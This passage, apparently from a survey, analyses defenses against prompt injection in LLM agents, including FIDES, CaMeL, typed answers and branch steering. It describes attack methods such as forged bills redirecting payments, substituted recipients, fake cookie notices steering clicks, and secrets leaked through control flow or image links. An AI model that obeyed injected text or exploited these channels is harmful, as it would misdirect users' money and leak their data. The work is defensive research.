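AgentDojo's scoring can overstate how well a strict system completes tasks. In one banking task, the user wants the agent to change a password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transactions' subject lines, so the planner judged a payment suspicious from its large amount alone and changed the password. AgentDojo counted this as a success. Costa and colleagues also tested a planner that had no means of reading hidden data, and it still earned credit on tasks where the right outcome was to do nothing.

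Kolluri and colleagues object to the usual comparison for a different reason. It compares a protected agent that gets no human help with an unprotected one that never has to ask for approval, although many deployed agents ask before consequential actions. With GPT-5, a basic agent that needs approval for every such action completes only 35.1% of tasks unaided. Adding label tracking, so that the agent asks only when a call breaks a policy, raises this to 43.4%, and FIDES reaches 57.1%. By this standard, enforcement lets an agent do more on its own. The argument is persuasive for products that already ask for approval, but less so for those whose users expect no interruptions.

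AgentDojo counts an attack as successful only if the agent carries out the attacker's goal. An agent can resist every injection in the benchmark and still copy a wrong date from untrusted data into a calendar entry, or let that data determine which of two permitted steps it takes.

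## Untrusted values in tool arguments and in what the user reads

The most common relaxation lets some of a tool's arguments come from untrusted text, while the planner still chooses which tool to call from trusted input. The dual-LLM pattern, CaMeL and FIDES all allow this because much office work consists of passing on what other people wrote.

### Trusted calls with untrusted contents

Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a summary of the top three emails to be sent to someone on Slack. The FIDES planner has the quarantined LLM write the summary into a variable, then passes that variable to send_message with the recipient the user named. Only the message is untrusted. A policy that required every argument to be trusted would block the call. Costa and colleagues suggest a looser rule for send_message, which allows the call because it requires only the decision to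 send and the recipient to be trusted.

The looser rule gives anyone who can send the user an email some control over the summary. Costa and colleagues note that a sender could use one email to instruct the quarantined LLM to write an empty summary. A designer could prevent this by requiring trusted arguments after all, but that would also block every accurate summary of untrusted email.

Plans written in advance can also let untrusted text into tool arguments. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to email today's schedule to their boss. The plan fixes the tool and the boss's address, but malicious text in a calendar entry can still change the body of the email.

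A message can do harm even when its recipient is trusted. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a manipulated email to a coworker might ask them to approve a security-sensitive action or ignore an alert. It might also contain new injected instructions. If the coworker's assistant reads the message and treats colleagues as trusted, it will treat the attacker's text as trusted too, because the text came from the first user's account.

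### The recipient's address

The flaw that CaMeL's developers found in the dual-LLM pattern is more serious because an attacker could change the recipient. In the example of Bob's document, the address comes from meeting notes that an attacker may have edited. Willison, who had proposed the pattern two years earlier, wrote that the flaw was new to him.

Such an attack doesn't need an injected instruction. *SPA* points out that an agent can follow the user's intended steps exactly and still send money to a bank account that an attacker chose. Restricting the quarantined LLM to a particular type of answer doesn't help either, since an attacker's email address also has the right type. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) describes a similar weakness in its own defense for browsing agents, where deceptive content can lead the agent to add the wrong person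 as a contributor to a software project.

CaMeL's Sources tag lets a policy catch the false address by its origin. The document's Readers tag also lets a policy refuse to send the document to anyone not permitted to read it, even if the system does not assess whether the address can be trusted.

Neither check ensures that Bob gets the right document. The document's name also comes from the notes, so someone who can edit them could replace it with the name of another document Bob is allowed to read. A policy could require the name to be trusted too, but the user's request doesn't contain it, so the agent would have to ask the user.

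### Policies for each argument

These examples suggest that a policy should depend on what each argument does. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, build a monitor called PACT on this idea. It assigns each argument one of six roles: target (such as a recipient or web address), command, credential, content, selector or control. Each role has a minimum level of trust and a list of forbidden sources. PACT's scale runs upward from external data through tool output and user input to trusted constants. For an argument with value v, trust level τ(v) and set of sources O(v), the main conditions are

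τ(v) ≥ τ_min and O(v) ∩ F = ∅,

where τ_min is the minimum for that argument and F is its set of forbidden sources. A web page may therefore supply the body of an email but not its recipient.

Fan and colleagues prove that a monitor with one rule for the whole call can't allow an untrusted email body while blocking an untrusted recipient. Suppose a user asks an agent to email a summary of a web page. The page supplies the body in two runs, but the user supplies the recipient in the first and the page supplies it in the second. Both calls contain an untrusted argument, so a monitor that checks only whether any argument is untrusted must allow both or block both.

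PACT made no errors when tested on 17 such scenarios. The simplified version of FIDES used for comparison blocked three legitimate actions and missed five of the eight attacks. The simplified version of CaMeL stopped every attack but blocked six legitimate actions. Both versions judged each call as a whole, whereas the real FIDES labels every argument separately and the real CaMeL's policies receive each argument with its tags. The result is therefore good evidence against whole-call policies, but little evidence of how the real systems would perform.

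The advantage was smaller when PACT had to infer roles and sources. On AgentDojo with the three strongest models tested, it stopped every injection and completed 38.1% to 46.4% of tasks, compared with 28.9% to 30.9% for CaMeL and 46.4% to 59.8% for the unprotected agent.

*Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) measures which attacks still succeed under a policy of this kind. Its system, IntentFlow, strictly checks arguments that decide whom or what a call reaches, such as recipients, attachments and file paths. In a test of 200 synthetic attacks, none of the 134 on these arguments succeeded, and neither did any of the 34 on database queries. But 24 of the 32 attacks on content fields succeeded, including every one on an email's subject, an event's description or a file's contents. Better labeling would not have stopped these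 attacks, because the researchers had already supplied the correct roles, labels and user intentions, and the policy still permitted them.

Ameur and colleagues also tested errors that don't involve untrusted data. For example, a user asks the agent to email their manager, and the agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory. The directory is trusted, so a check on sources accepts the address. In 50 such cases, checking sources alone stopped none of the wrong calls. IntentFlow stopped all of them because it also compares each value with what the user authorized. Integrity noninterference would not rule out these errors, since it restricts only the influence of untrusted data.

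Someone still has to decide which arguments are dangerous. When IntentFlow had to infer this for 150 arguments from outside tools, it missed 25.9% of those that needed strict checks. A field that looks like plain content can also carry secrets. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into checks on tool calls, describes a test attack in which the subject line of a zero-dollar transfer contains the user's payment data.

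### Text that the user reads

The user's screen is also an output. In the dual-LLM pattern, the controller shows the user a summary without passing it to the planner, so a compromised quarantined LLM can put any text there. Noninterference can't apply to a summary of untrusted email, but a designer can still limit what the text can do.

Willison concentrates on leaks. If untrusted text and private data might mix, he would let the assistant show only links to sites on an approved list, because an address can carry data to whoever runs the site. Images need the same control and are more dangerous than links, because merely displaying one sends a request to its address. EchoLeak used this route. Even with both precautions, injected text might persuade the user to copy private data to an outside website. Willison is generally skeptical of using AI to detect attacks, but he thinks a model that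 warns users about this might be worth having, since a false alarm would do little harm.

FIDES leaves replies to the user unchecked by default. In the AgentDojo tests, its policies blocked outgoing messages that contained untrusted links, but that rule did not cover the final reply. Costa and colleagues say a developer can move the policy check so that it also covers replies. An application that automatically loads images in replies would need such a check, or another control on image addresses, because a reply could otherwise leak data without the user doing anything.

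Even if a defense prevents leaks, an attacker can still change what the user believes. In one AgentDojo attack, the attacker plants text in travel data instructing the assistant to recommend a particular place in glowing terms. Costa and colleagues call this a text-to-text attack and do not protect against it, because it changes no tool call and reveals no secret. They could restrict replies to trusted text, but they expect that to make the agent much less useful. A less restrictive precaution is for the application to use the label to mark the untrusted part of a reply on screen. The user would then know where that text came from, but not whether it is true.

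*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that CaMeL explicitly excludes such attacks from its goals, and warns that the gap will grow as people act on more text from agents. The warning is reasonable because a false summary could lead a user to sign a contract even if the agent never called a protected tool.

### Paying as a file instructs

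The hardest case for these policies is a user who wants the agent to follow instructions in an untrusted document. One of AgentDojo's banking tasks is to pay a bill stored in a file. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reproduces the bill, which charges 98.70 for a car rental and includes instructions to pay by bank transfer to a stated account. Even without an attack, the file therefore contains a stranger's payment instruction that the user wants the agent to follow.

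Costa and colleagues class paying a bill as data-independent because the agent can pay any bill with the same sequence of calls: read the file, have the quarantined LLM extract the details, and send the money. If the FIDES planner follows this sequence, it never sees the bill's text, so an instruction added to the bill can't make it plan a second payment. But the policy in the FIDES tests ignored the labels on arguments, so it would let the agent pay whatever account the quarantined LLM extracted, even if an attacker had put that account in the bill.

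Garby and colleagues recorded this kind of failure in Randori, their banking agent. Attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs, both with GPT-5.2 on the same task and injection. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Randori paid because its plan endorsed what it read from the file.

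They argue that information-flow control cannot stop such attacks because they are semantic, meaning that the agent could stop them only by judging what the text says. Their main evidence is that four independent systems fail on the same cases. By their account, one of the two attacks that succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation was a payment directed by a document. The other came from the travel tasks, where the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word and AgentDojo's text-matching test counted the quotation as a successful attack. They attribute one of the two injections that FIDES's developers discounted, and TACIT's only failure in 1,926 trials, to the same cause. TACIT, the system in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), has agents write Scala programs and uses the compiler to check what each program may access.

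The agreement among the four systems is weaker than it sounds, because no single failure appeared in all of them. The payment case appeared in CaMeL and Randori, and the hotel reviews in CaMeL, FIDES and TACIT. All four were also tested on the same benchmark, so an awkward task or a faulty scoring rule would affect several of them however different their designs.

FIDES labels the text of the hotel reviews correctly and could block it, but its developers chose not to because users ask for reviews in order to read them. The example is therefore poor evidence of a limit on what information-flow control can enforce.

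For the payment, Garby and colleagues show that a stricter policy works. With endorsement switched off, Randori resisted every attack. CaMeL with its policies on also blocked every attack in the runs that finished. But the stricter version of Randori completed ordinary tasks in only 30 of 48 runs instead of 36 with Qwen3.7-plus, and in 26 instead of 31 with MiMo-v2.5. Some of that loss comes from harmless files that the agent could no longer act on.

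The tradeoff is unavoidable if the policy depends only on the request, the tool and the labels. An honest bill and a forged one in the same file have the same label and lead to the same call, so the policy must allow both payments or block both. In this narrower sense Garby and colleagues are right, because a label records where text came from, not whether it is genuine.

A policy can do better by checking the account number itself. *NOMOS* allows a payment only if the user named the recipient or has paid them before. This would stop payment of a forged bill with an unfamiliar account and still allow payment of a regular bill, but it would also block the first payment to a new supplier. For agents that shop online, *Environment Steering* (2026) requires only that the recipient's account appear in a bill the agent fetched. This blocks account numbers from other sources, but it allows a forged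 bill and might allow an account that an attacker added to a genuine bill.

Tracking how the account number was retrieved doesn't distinguish a forged bill from a genuine one either. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) counts how many untrusted retrievals in a row fed into a value and treats two or more as a sign of an attack. An account number read directly from a forged bill has a count of one, the same as one read from a genuine bill.

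The recorded failures therefore mostly result from loose policies, and rules like the one in *NOMOS* could prevent many of them without blocking every bill. The remaining problem is a payment to someone the user has never dealt with, based on an unauthenticated document. A digital signature from a known supplier would give the genuine bill a different label, so a policy could distinguish it from a forgery. Without some such trusted information, a human clerk who had only the bill would face the same problem.

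## Short answers that steer the planner

In the meeting request, the planner must act on a yes-or-no answer drawn from untrusted emails. The dual-LLM pattern allowed this from the start, because Willison made an exception for answers that software can check against a fixed set of categories. Unlike an untrusted argument, such an answer reaches the planner itself.

### Labels that carry a type

Costa and colleagues make the exception formal in FIDES by adding a type to each label. They order the types by how much information a value can carry:

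bool ⊑ enum["a", "b", "c"] ⊑ string.

A Boolean has two possible values, an enumeration has as many as its list of options, and a string has no fixed limit. The full label is a pair (ℓ, μ), where ℓ is the security label and μ is the type. Two labels combine part by part:

(ℓ₁, μ₁) ⊔ (ℓ₂, μ₂) = (ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂, μ₁ ⊔ μ₂).

The pairs still form a lattice, so FIDES can track and check them as it does any other label. A yes-or-no answer drawn from public, untrusted text gets the label ((U, L), bool), while a free-text answer from the same source gets ((U, L), string). A policy for consequential actions can accept the yes-or-no answer and reject the free-text one.

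This works only if the recorded type is correct. FIDES ensures this through constrained decoding, which restricts what the quarantined LLM can generate. The model can still give a false answer, but not one of the wrong type. *SPA* applies the same control through the model's API, which holds each reply to a schema for that step. Its quarantined model has no access to the plan and is instructed to return a failure value, where the schema has one, if it can't complete the step from its inputs.

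### The meeting request, call by call

Costa and colleagues test their examples against a strict rule, under which a tool call is safe if the planner chose it using only trusted inputs. The rule covers the decision to make a call but not the call's arguments. The table traces the meeting request in the case where one of the emails does ask for a meeting, and it leaves out confidentiality.

| Call | What happens | Planner's conversation afterward |
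|---|---|---|
| 1. read_emails | The untrusted emails go into a variable | Trusted |
| 2. query_llm, Boolean output | The answer goes into a second variable, labeled as an untrusted Boolean | Trusted |
| 3. inspect | The planner reads the answer, "true" | Contains an untrusted Boolean |
| 4. query_llm, event details | The date, time and guests go into a third variable | Contains an untrusted Boolean |
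| 5. set_event | The tool creates the event from the third variable | Contains an untrusted Boolean |

The planner chooses the first three calls from trusted input. Call 3 puts the answer into the conversation, and every later decision depends on that answer, so every call from call 4 on breaks the strict rule. Call 4 only queries a model that has no tools, and Costa and colleagues treat such queries as inconsequential. The violation matters at call 5 because that call changes the user's calendar.

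The looser policy, which accepts an untrusted Boolean, allows call 5 because untrusted data has influenced the decision by only one bit. That one bit doesn't include the event's details, which carry much more information.

Costa and colleagues also suggest letting the quarantined LLM choose from a list of tasks, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding an email. A choice among three tasks carries about 1.6 bits, only slightly more than a Boolean. But it could let the sender of an email influence which tool the agent uses, and forwarding an email can expose private data in a way that an unwanted calendar entry can't.

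### How much short answers can carry

An answer that must be one of n options carries at most log₂ n bits. A Boolean therefore carries at most one bit, and a choice among eight categories at most three. If the planner reads k such answers, it can see at most nᵏ different series of answers, so together they carry at most

log₂(nᵏ) = k log₂ n bits.

The limit holds even if the planner bases each question on earlier answers, because each answer still leads to at most n continuations. Ten answers, each chosen from eight options, can carry up to 30 bits. That is enough to distinguish about a billion cases, more than the number of six-letter strings.

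FIDES's type lattice limits the size of each answer but not the number of answers. Joining two Booleans gives a Boolean, so a conversation has the same label after ten inspected Booleans as after one. A policy that checks only this label would accept both, although ten Booleans can select among 1,024 courses of action. That figure covers only one run, and an assistant that checks the mailbox every hour gives senders a new set of answers to influence each time.

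Some designs allow much larger answers. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) lets the planner read integers, decimal numbers, Booleans and choices from a fixed set, alone or in combination. It caps the length of lists to prevent "decoding attacks", presumably because a long list of numbers could spell out text.

Their bug-fixing agent shows how much information a few typed fields can carry. A quarantined agent reads the bug report and returns a list of suspicious regions of code, each with a file number, a start line, an end line and one of eight roles. In a repository with 4,096 files of up to 1,024 lines each, a single region could carry 12 + 10 + 10 + 3 = 35 bits. These fields can steer the planner in detail even though they contain no sentences.

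The number of people who can influence each answer also matters. In the FIDES example, one query covers all three emails, so a malicious sender might hide a colleague's genuine request by changing the answer to "no". Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a "map-reduce" pattern that avoids this by giving each document to a separate quarantined LLM. In their example, an agent looks for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounting department, and each quarantined LLM returns one Boolean about one file. A hundred files produce up to 100 bits, but someone who controls a single file controls only one of them.

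### Carrying an instruction and doing harm

Arguments for short answers often merge two claims, that they can't carry an injected instruction and that they can't do harm. The first is well supported. The planner reads a value such as "true" or "7" where it expects one, and the attacker has no room to write a command. For enumerations, this holds only if the list of options comes from a trusted source. Jacob and colleagues have the application's designer vet every option in advance, whereas FIDES's planner writes the list when it makes the query.

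Dongol proves a conditional version of the first claim by comparing an agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan but never follows instructions in untrusted text. If nothing that enters the model's context can act as an instruction, the two agents take the same steps, whatever the plan. Dongol names a typed interface as one way to meet this condition. Meeting it also depends on the model, because no filter could protect a model that treated every value as an instruction.

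The proof doesn't establish the second claim, because a false answer would mislead the reference agent in the same way. Whether a short answer can do harm depends on what it decides. In the invoice example, an attacker who writes a malicious file can only get it sent to the accounting department, and could do the same with a real invoice. But a Boolean could also decide whether the agent pays an invoice, and that answer carries one bit whatever the invoice's amount.

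Short answers can also leak secrets. In one of Dongol's test cases, an answer that depends on the user's private notes determines whether the agent sends an attacker a 1 or a 0. Both messages are public constants and pass the label check, yet the attacker learns something about the notes. A single bit can be the whole secret if the question is whether the user has a particular illness.

Counting bits is therefore most useful for ruling out attacks that need a lot of information, such as writing a new command or copying a long document. It is a poor measure of risk when the planner has already prepared a dangerous action and needs only a yes to carry it out.

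### Tests of typed answers

FIDES's evaluation doesn't show how well its exception works. Costa and colleagues left out constrained decoding because they found it unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks. The tested planner could still ask for a Boolean and reveal the answer, but nothing forced the quarantined LLM to return one, and the policies made no exception for Booleans.

In one of Costa and colleagues' example runs, a user asks the agent to check the reviews of a hotel in Paris and book it for four nights if its rating is above 4. The quarantined LLM answers "true", the planner reveals the answer and the agent makes the booking. The researchers' policy for hotel reservations requires a trusted decision, so it would have blocked this booking if checks had been on. A policy with an exception for Booleans would have allowed it. The user had already chosen the hotel and the dates, so a dishonest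 reviewer could at most cause or prevent that booking.

Jacob and colleagues did measure typed answers, in three kinds of agent that have to act on untrusted content:

- A shopping agent, tested on 500 requests, decides whether to buy a product partly from its reviews. A quarantined LLM reads each review and returns two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The planner sees only the median of each score and the number of reviews.
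- A scheduling agent arranges meetings by email between 100 pairs of simulated people. The planner receives a list of suggested time slots and never sees the other person's emails. A description of the meeting goes into the calendar through a variable that the planner can't read.
- The bug-fixing agent works on 180 real issues from SWE-bench Lite, a standard test of software repair. A planner that hasn't seen the bug report writes three repair plans from the list of regions, and a quarantined judge that has seen it returns the number of the best one.

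| Agent | Model | Tasks completed without an attack, unprotected → typed answers | Successful attacks, unprotected → typed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% → 22.4% | 31.7% → 0% |
| Scheduling | GPT-4o | 90% → 91% | 63% → 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% → 45% | 98.9% → 0% |

The first two agents showed no measurable loss of performance, because they needed only a few numbers or time slots from the untrusted text. The bug-fixing agent failed to fix about a third of the issues it could otherwise have solved. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to the loss of the report's natural-language explanation, which often matters in a repair. They also needed considerable testing to find a workable set of fields for this agent. Typed answers can therefore make some data-dependent tasks practical with little loss of performance, but they suit tasks that depend on a few facts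 better than tasks that require understanding a document.

The attack results support the first claim more than the second. The three attacks were fixed texts that commanded the agent to leave the product's page, reveal the calendar's contents or create an extra file. None was designed to make the quarantined LLM return misleading values. Jacob and colleagues place such attacks outside their threat model, but acknowledge that they could still mislead the planner. For instance, a false bug report might direct the agent to code that works, and a mistaken repair could introduce a fault.

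The shopping agent has some protection even against false values. One dishonest review can shift a median only slightly when there are many honest ones, though a seller who writes most of the reviews could control it. More generally, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining the separate answers with ordinary software that tolerates tampering with any one of them.

### Bounded endorsement

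Garby and colleagues object that FIDES's exception is hard to audit. When a policy admits an untrusted Boolean, someone reviewing the run can't tell whether the value is the harmless exception the designer intended or a real leak. The objection is fair because a general policy admits every Boolean, regardless of its source or the question it answers.

Their own language relaxes the rules through an explicit endorsement command, and they sketch a restricted version, bounded_endorse, for which the programmer fixes a finite list of permitted values in advance. If an untrusted value is on the list, the function returns a trusted copy. Otherwise it returns the original, still labeled untrusted, and any tool that requires trusted data will reject it. The program can continue in either case. With n values on the list, each endorsement lets at most log₂ n bits of an attacker's choice become trusted.

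The function first endorses a copy of the untrusted value, then compares that copy with the list and releases it only if it matches. If the function compared the untrusted value with the list before endorsing it, the test would depend on untrusted data, and everything done as a result, including the endorsement, would count as untrusted.

The bound holds only if the list is part of the program's fixed text and model-generated code cannot access the unrestricted command. Garby and colleagues have not yet proved a quantitative bound for the construction. Their existing proof that endorsement can't leak secrets still applies, because bounded_endorse adds no new rule to the language.

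Bounded endorsement suits Booleans and category names, but it would not have helped Garby and colleagues' banking agent with payments. The agent endorses account numbers and amounts extracted from files, and a programmer can't list all of these in advance. They conclude that no log₂ n limit applies there, and that the user's decision to have the agent act on the file justifies trusting these values.

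## Branches fixed in advance but chosen by untrusted data

In CaMeL, the planner writes a program first, and a short answer drawn from untrusted text can then determine which branch runs. The answer never reaches the planner. Control-flow integrity allows this, so how well that property protects the user depends on what the program contains.

### How much a plan permits

If a plan allows N tool sequences, untrusted data can convey at most log₂ N bits through the choice of tools. In the meeting plan, the agent either reads the emails and stops or reads them and creates an event, so N is 2. Three yes-or-no branches, one after another, allow up to 2³ = 8 sequences. If the plan reaches each later branch only when the previous test fails, there are at most four. A loop can remove the limit if untrusted data determines how often it repeats.

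The number of possible sequences does not measure how harmful each one is. A plan with eight sequences that only sort a mailbox is less dangerous than a plan with two, one of which pays an invoice. But a plan that allows almost every sequence gives little protection, and such a plan has appeared in tests.

Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL without its policies on a banking task in which the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. The planner had no access to the file, so it couldn't plan for the specific tools the instructions would require. It wrote what the researchers call an "interpreter loop", with a branch for each tool, and the file's contents determined which tools ran. Of the five injections that succeeded against CaMeL without policies, two were on this task, one with GPT-5.2 and one with MiMo-v2.5.

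The researchers had put this task and attack among the 97 pairings that a fixed plan should resist by itself, but the plan contained every tool the attack needed. AgentDojo's banking tasks come with eleven tools, so a loop that can select any of them at each step allows 11⁵ = 161,051 sequences of five calls. Both runs stayed within their plans, so control-flow integrity held, but it ruled out almost no sequences of calls.

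This is hard to call a planning mistake, since the user had asked for whatever was written in the file, and a narrower plan would have failed on many benign files. The remaining protection was the policy on each tool call. With policies on, CaMeL resisted the attack in all 313 completed runs of those 97 pairings.

### Plans for agents that operate a computer

Plans also need more branches when the agent works through a screen. A computer-use agent normally looks at a new screenshot before each click or keystroke. Foerster and colleagues kept the planner from seeing the screen. Their planner writes one program in advance, with branches for the situations the screen might present.

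The method is called NOVA, for Navigating via Observation, Verification, and Action. At each step, a quarantined vision model describes the screen. A quarantined language model then checks the description against a condition the planner wrote, such as whether a cookie banner is visible, and returns true or false. The interpreter takes the matching branch and carries out its action, often a click at coordinates the vision model supplied.

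The table compares the average plan on AgentDojo with plans for computer use, before and after the researchers introduced NOVA.

| | AgentDojo | Computer use, before NOVA | Computer use, with NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Conditional branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |

About half the steps in a computer-use plan are fallbacks that a given run never reaches. Many handle routine events, such as a cookie notice, a failed click or a browser that is already open. The researchers describe these fallbacks in the planner's system prompt so the planner doesn't have to work them out for every task.

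On OSWorld, a benchmark of realistic computer tasks, the design kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models and improved that of smaller open-source models by up to 19%. The researchers score agents by the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds, which overstates what a user would get without a way to recognize the successful attempt. Even so, the results show that a planner can do a good deal of work without seeing the screen. The performance loss is still much larger than on AgentDojo, where hiding data from FIDES's planner no longer reduced task completion once the model was GPT-5.

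The extra branches also increase the number of actions that untrusted data can trigger. Advertisements and forum posts from strangers appear in the same screenshot as everything else. If an advertisement looks like a cookie notice, the vision model may report a notice, and the agent may click through to an attacker's website. This is a case of branch steering, because the agent is still following its plan, which includes a click to dismiss cookie notices. Foerster and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the task and the available tools and can roughly predict the plan. That assumption is strong for an unusual task but reasonable for the routines, which almost every browsing plan contains.

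Policies that check arguments, such as an email's recipient, are hard to apply here. A click has only coordinates, and the same click might log the user in or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen. Foerster and colleagues therefore left out the policies of CaMeL and FIDES and examined two other checks:

- A consistency check compares the vision model's answer with the Document Object Model (DOM), the browser's own record of what is on the page.
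- A consensus check asks a different vision model whether the answer fits the screenshot and the planner's instruction.

Both checks have gaps. Whoever supplies an advertisement also supplies its part of the DOM, so a false notice can look the same on screen and in the DOM. Altered pixels in an image can lead the vision model to return a wrong answer that the checker accepts. Foerster and colleagues conclude that any defense against branch steering on a screen will be probabilistic. The fixed plan rules out unplanned steps with certainty, but the choice among planned steps again depends on how easily a model can be fooled.

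### Explicit secrecy

The path an agent takes can also reveal secrets. FIDES accepts this openly, and Costa and colleagues define what it guarantees instead.

They model everything the tools can read or write as a datastore d, whose variables are either public or secret. The attacker sees the public variables. Two datastores are low-equivalent, written d₁ =_L d₂, if their public variables have the same values. Each step of the agent has a function that describes its effect on the datastore. A tool call may change some variables, while a query to the model changes none. Let g be the combined effect of the steps in a run that starts from d₁. Explicit secrecy requires that, for every such run, including unfinished ones,

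g(d₁) =_L g(d₂) for every d₂ with d₁ =_L d₂.

The noninterference test would run the agent again on d₂. Explicit secrecy instead takes the steps the agent chose on d₁ and applies them to d₂, even if the agent would have chosen different steps on d₂.

Suppose s is a secret bit and p is a public variable. The step "p = s" violates explicit secrecy because its effect on p depends on s. Now suppose a program instead takes the step "p = 1" if s is 1 and "p = 0" if s is 0. Each of these steps has the same effect on every datastore, so both runs satisfy explicit secrecy, yet p always ends up equal to s.

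Costa and colleagues accept this gap so that an agent can act publicly after it has read something secret. They note that web browsers and TaintDroid, which tracks private data in Android apps, make the same compromise. In their view, explicit secrecy combined with rules about which actions an agent may take is enough to stop most practical injection attacks. That is plausible for an attack that tries to copy out a document, since each decision reveals only a little, but less so when the secret is itself a yes or no. Garby and colleagues add that explicit secrecy is weakest where data and control are interchangeable, as they are when a model writes code, and that an attacker can then leak data efficiently through control flow.

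Garby and colleagues describe the strength of FIDES's guarantee in two different ways. They say at one point that it has a noninterference theorem for one fixed agent loop, and later describe its confidentiality guarantee as explicit secrecy. The later description matches what Costa and colleagues say about confidentiality in their own section on guarantees. Explicit secrecy is noninterference applied to one execution path at a time, so the two descriptions sound similar, but the difference matters whenever a secret can change the path.

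FIDES relies on its policies for integrity. Costa and colleagues' informal rule covers only the decision to make a call, while their formal policy for consequential actions also covers the call's arguments. Both restrict the choice of call, because the label on the planner's decision reflects everything the planner has read. An exception for untrusted Booleans lets untrusted data influence that choice again.

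The confidentiality policy is looser in this respect because it checks the labels on the arguments but not the label on the decision. If the planner has read a secret, that secret can determine which of two stored public values the planner sends, and either value passes the check. A policy also cannot check the label of a call that the agent decides not to make.

### Tagged agents with and without a branch

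Dongol analyzed this kind of leak in Isabelle/HOL, a system for writing proofs that a computer can check. Three of his 25 example agents follow the dual-LLM pattern. In each, a fixed plan gives the quarantined model the user's private notes and an attacker's email. An injection can't add a tool call, but it can make the quarantined model's answer depend on the notes.

Dongol judges each agent by relative security, which compares it with a reference agent that runs the same plan with a quarantined model that answers honestly. An agent fails if an attacker can use it to tell apart two versions of the user's secrets that no email would let them tell apart through the reference agent.

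| Agent | What the plan does with the answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No tags | Sends it to the attacker | Leaks |
| Tags on data | Tries to send it, but the monitor refuses because the answer is private | Secure, however the quarantined model behaves |
| Tags on data, with a branch | Uses it to choose between sending 1 and sending 0 | Leaks |

The tagged agent without a branch is secure because the attacker never receives a reply. The interpreter tags any answer computed from the notes as private, so the monitor refuses legitimate replies too. Dongol notes that the result amounts to noninterference, but the agent fails its task. The agent leaks again if the attacker can see the contents of a refused message, but not if the attacker can see only which tool the monitor refused.

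The tags don't stop the leak through this branch because the constants 1 and 0 are both public, so the monitor allows either. Explicit secrecy accepts this agent, even though nobody intended the disclosure. It rejects another of Dongol's agents, which sends the user's calendar, as the user wanted, to anyone who requests a meeting. Relative security rejects the first agent and accepts the second. Explicit secrecy depends on how information travels, which is a poor guide to whether the user meant to release it.

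A plan can leak in this way even if it contains no branch. In another example, the monitor lets the agent fetch only one approved web address, so no fetch can carry data. But an injection can make the requested address depend on a secret, so the monitor allows the fetch for some values of the secret and refuses it for others. An attacker who can see whether the fetch happened learns something about the secret.

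All these verdicts concern leaks. Dongol's model does not cover cases where a false answer causes the agent to take an unwanted action that reveals nothing.

### CaMeL's stricter mode and the branch not taken

Dongol's tags represent CaMeL's normal mode, in which a value inherits the tags of the values used to compute it. CaMeL's strict mode also adds the tags of the conditions that control the value. In the branch example, the condition depends on the private notes, so strict mode should mark both constants as private and the monitor should refuse to send either. Dongol writes that strict mode is designed to close this channel, but he did not model it.

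In tasks like the meeting request, a policy that required trusted data would block the event under the strict mode, even if its date and guests came from the user.

Tagging what happens inside a branch also leaves a gap, because information can flow through something that does not happen. Garby and colleagues found this problem in CaMeL's interpreter and trace it to work by Fenton in 1974, which Denning restated for conventional programs in 1976. A standard version uses three variables. At the start, x is a secret bit, and y and z are public:

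```
y = 1
z = 1
if x == 1:
    y = 0
if y == 1:
    z = 0
```

Suppose a monitor marks a variable as secret whenever the program changes it inside a branch that depends on a secret. The program has two possible runs.

| | x is 1 | x is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| After the test on x | y is 0 and secret | y is 1 and public |
| After the test on y | z is 1 and public | z is 0 and public |

In both runs, z ends up public and equal to x. The monitor correctly labels every assignment the program makes. But when x is 0, y doesn't change, so the monitor doesn't mark it as secret, even though y would have changed if x had been 1. When x is 1, the monitor leaves z public, even though z kept its value only because of the secret in y.

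CaMeL raises a variable's label only on the branch that the program takes. It can therefore block an email sent inside a branch that depends on secret data, yet still treat a variable as public when the program skips such a branch that would have changed it. The unchanged value can then reveal the secret, so applying control tags only to the code that runs does not guarantee noninterference.

Garby and colleagues prevent this in their language with the "no-high-upgrade" rule from Austin and Flanagan. The rule stops a program that tries to change a public variable inside a branch that depends on a secret. In the example, the program stops at "y = 0" when x is 1, so it can never finish with z public and equal to 1. An observer can still learn x from whether the program finishes, which Garby and colleagues' noninterference theorem permits.

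In an agent, the conversation with the model can play the same role as y. Suppose a program sends the model an extra message only if a secret is true. When the secret is false, the program sends nothing and the conversation keeps its public label, even though its contents depend on the secret. The model's next answer could then reveal the secret under a public label. Garby and colleagues' interpreter prevents this by refusing to add the message to a public conversation when the secret is true.

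### Tainting both branches

A system can avoid stopping the program if it knows what both branches contain. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach in GAAP, a system that controls what personal data an agent may disclose and to whom. GAAP covers both explicit and implicit flows.

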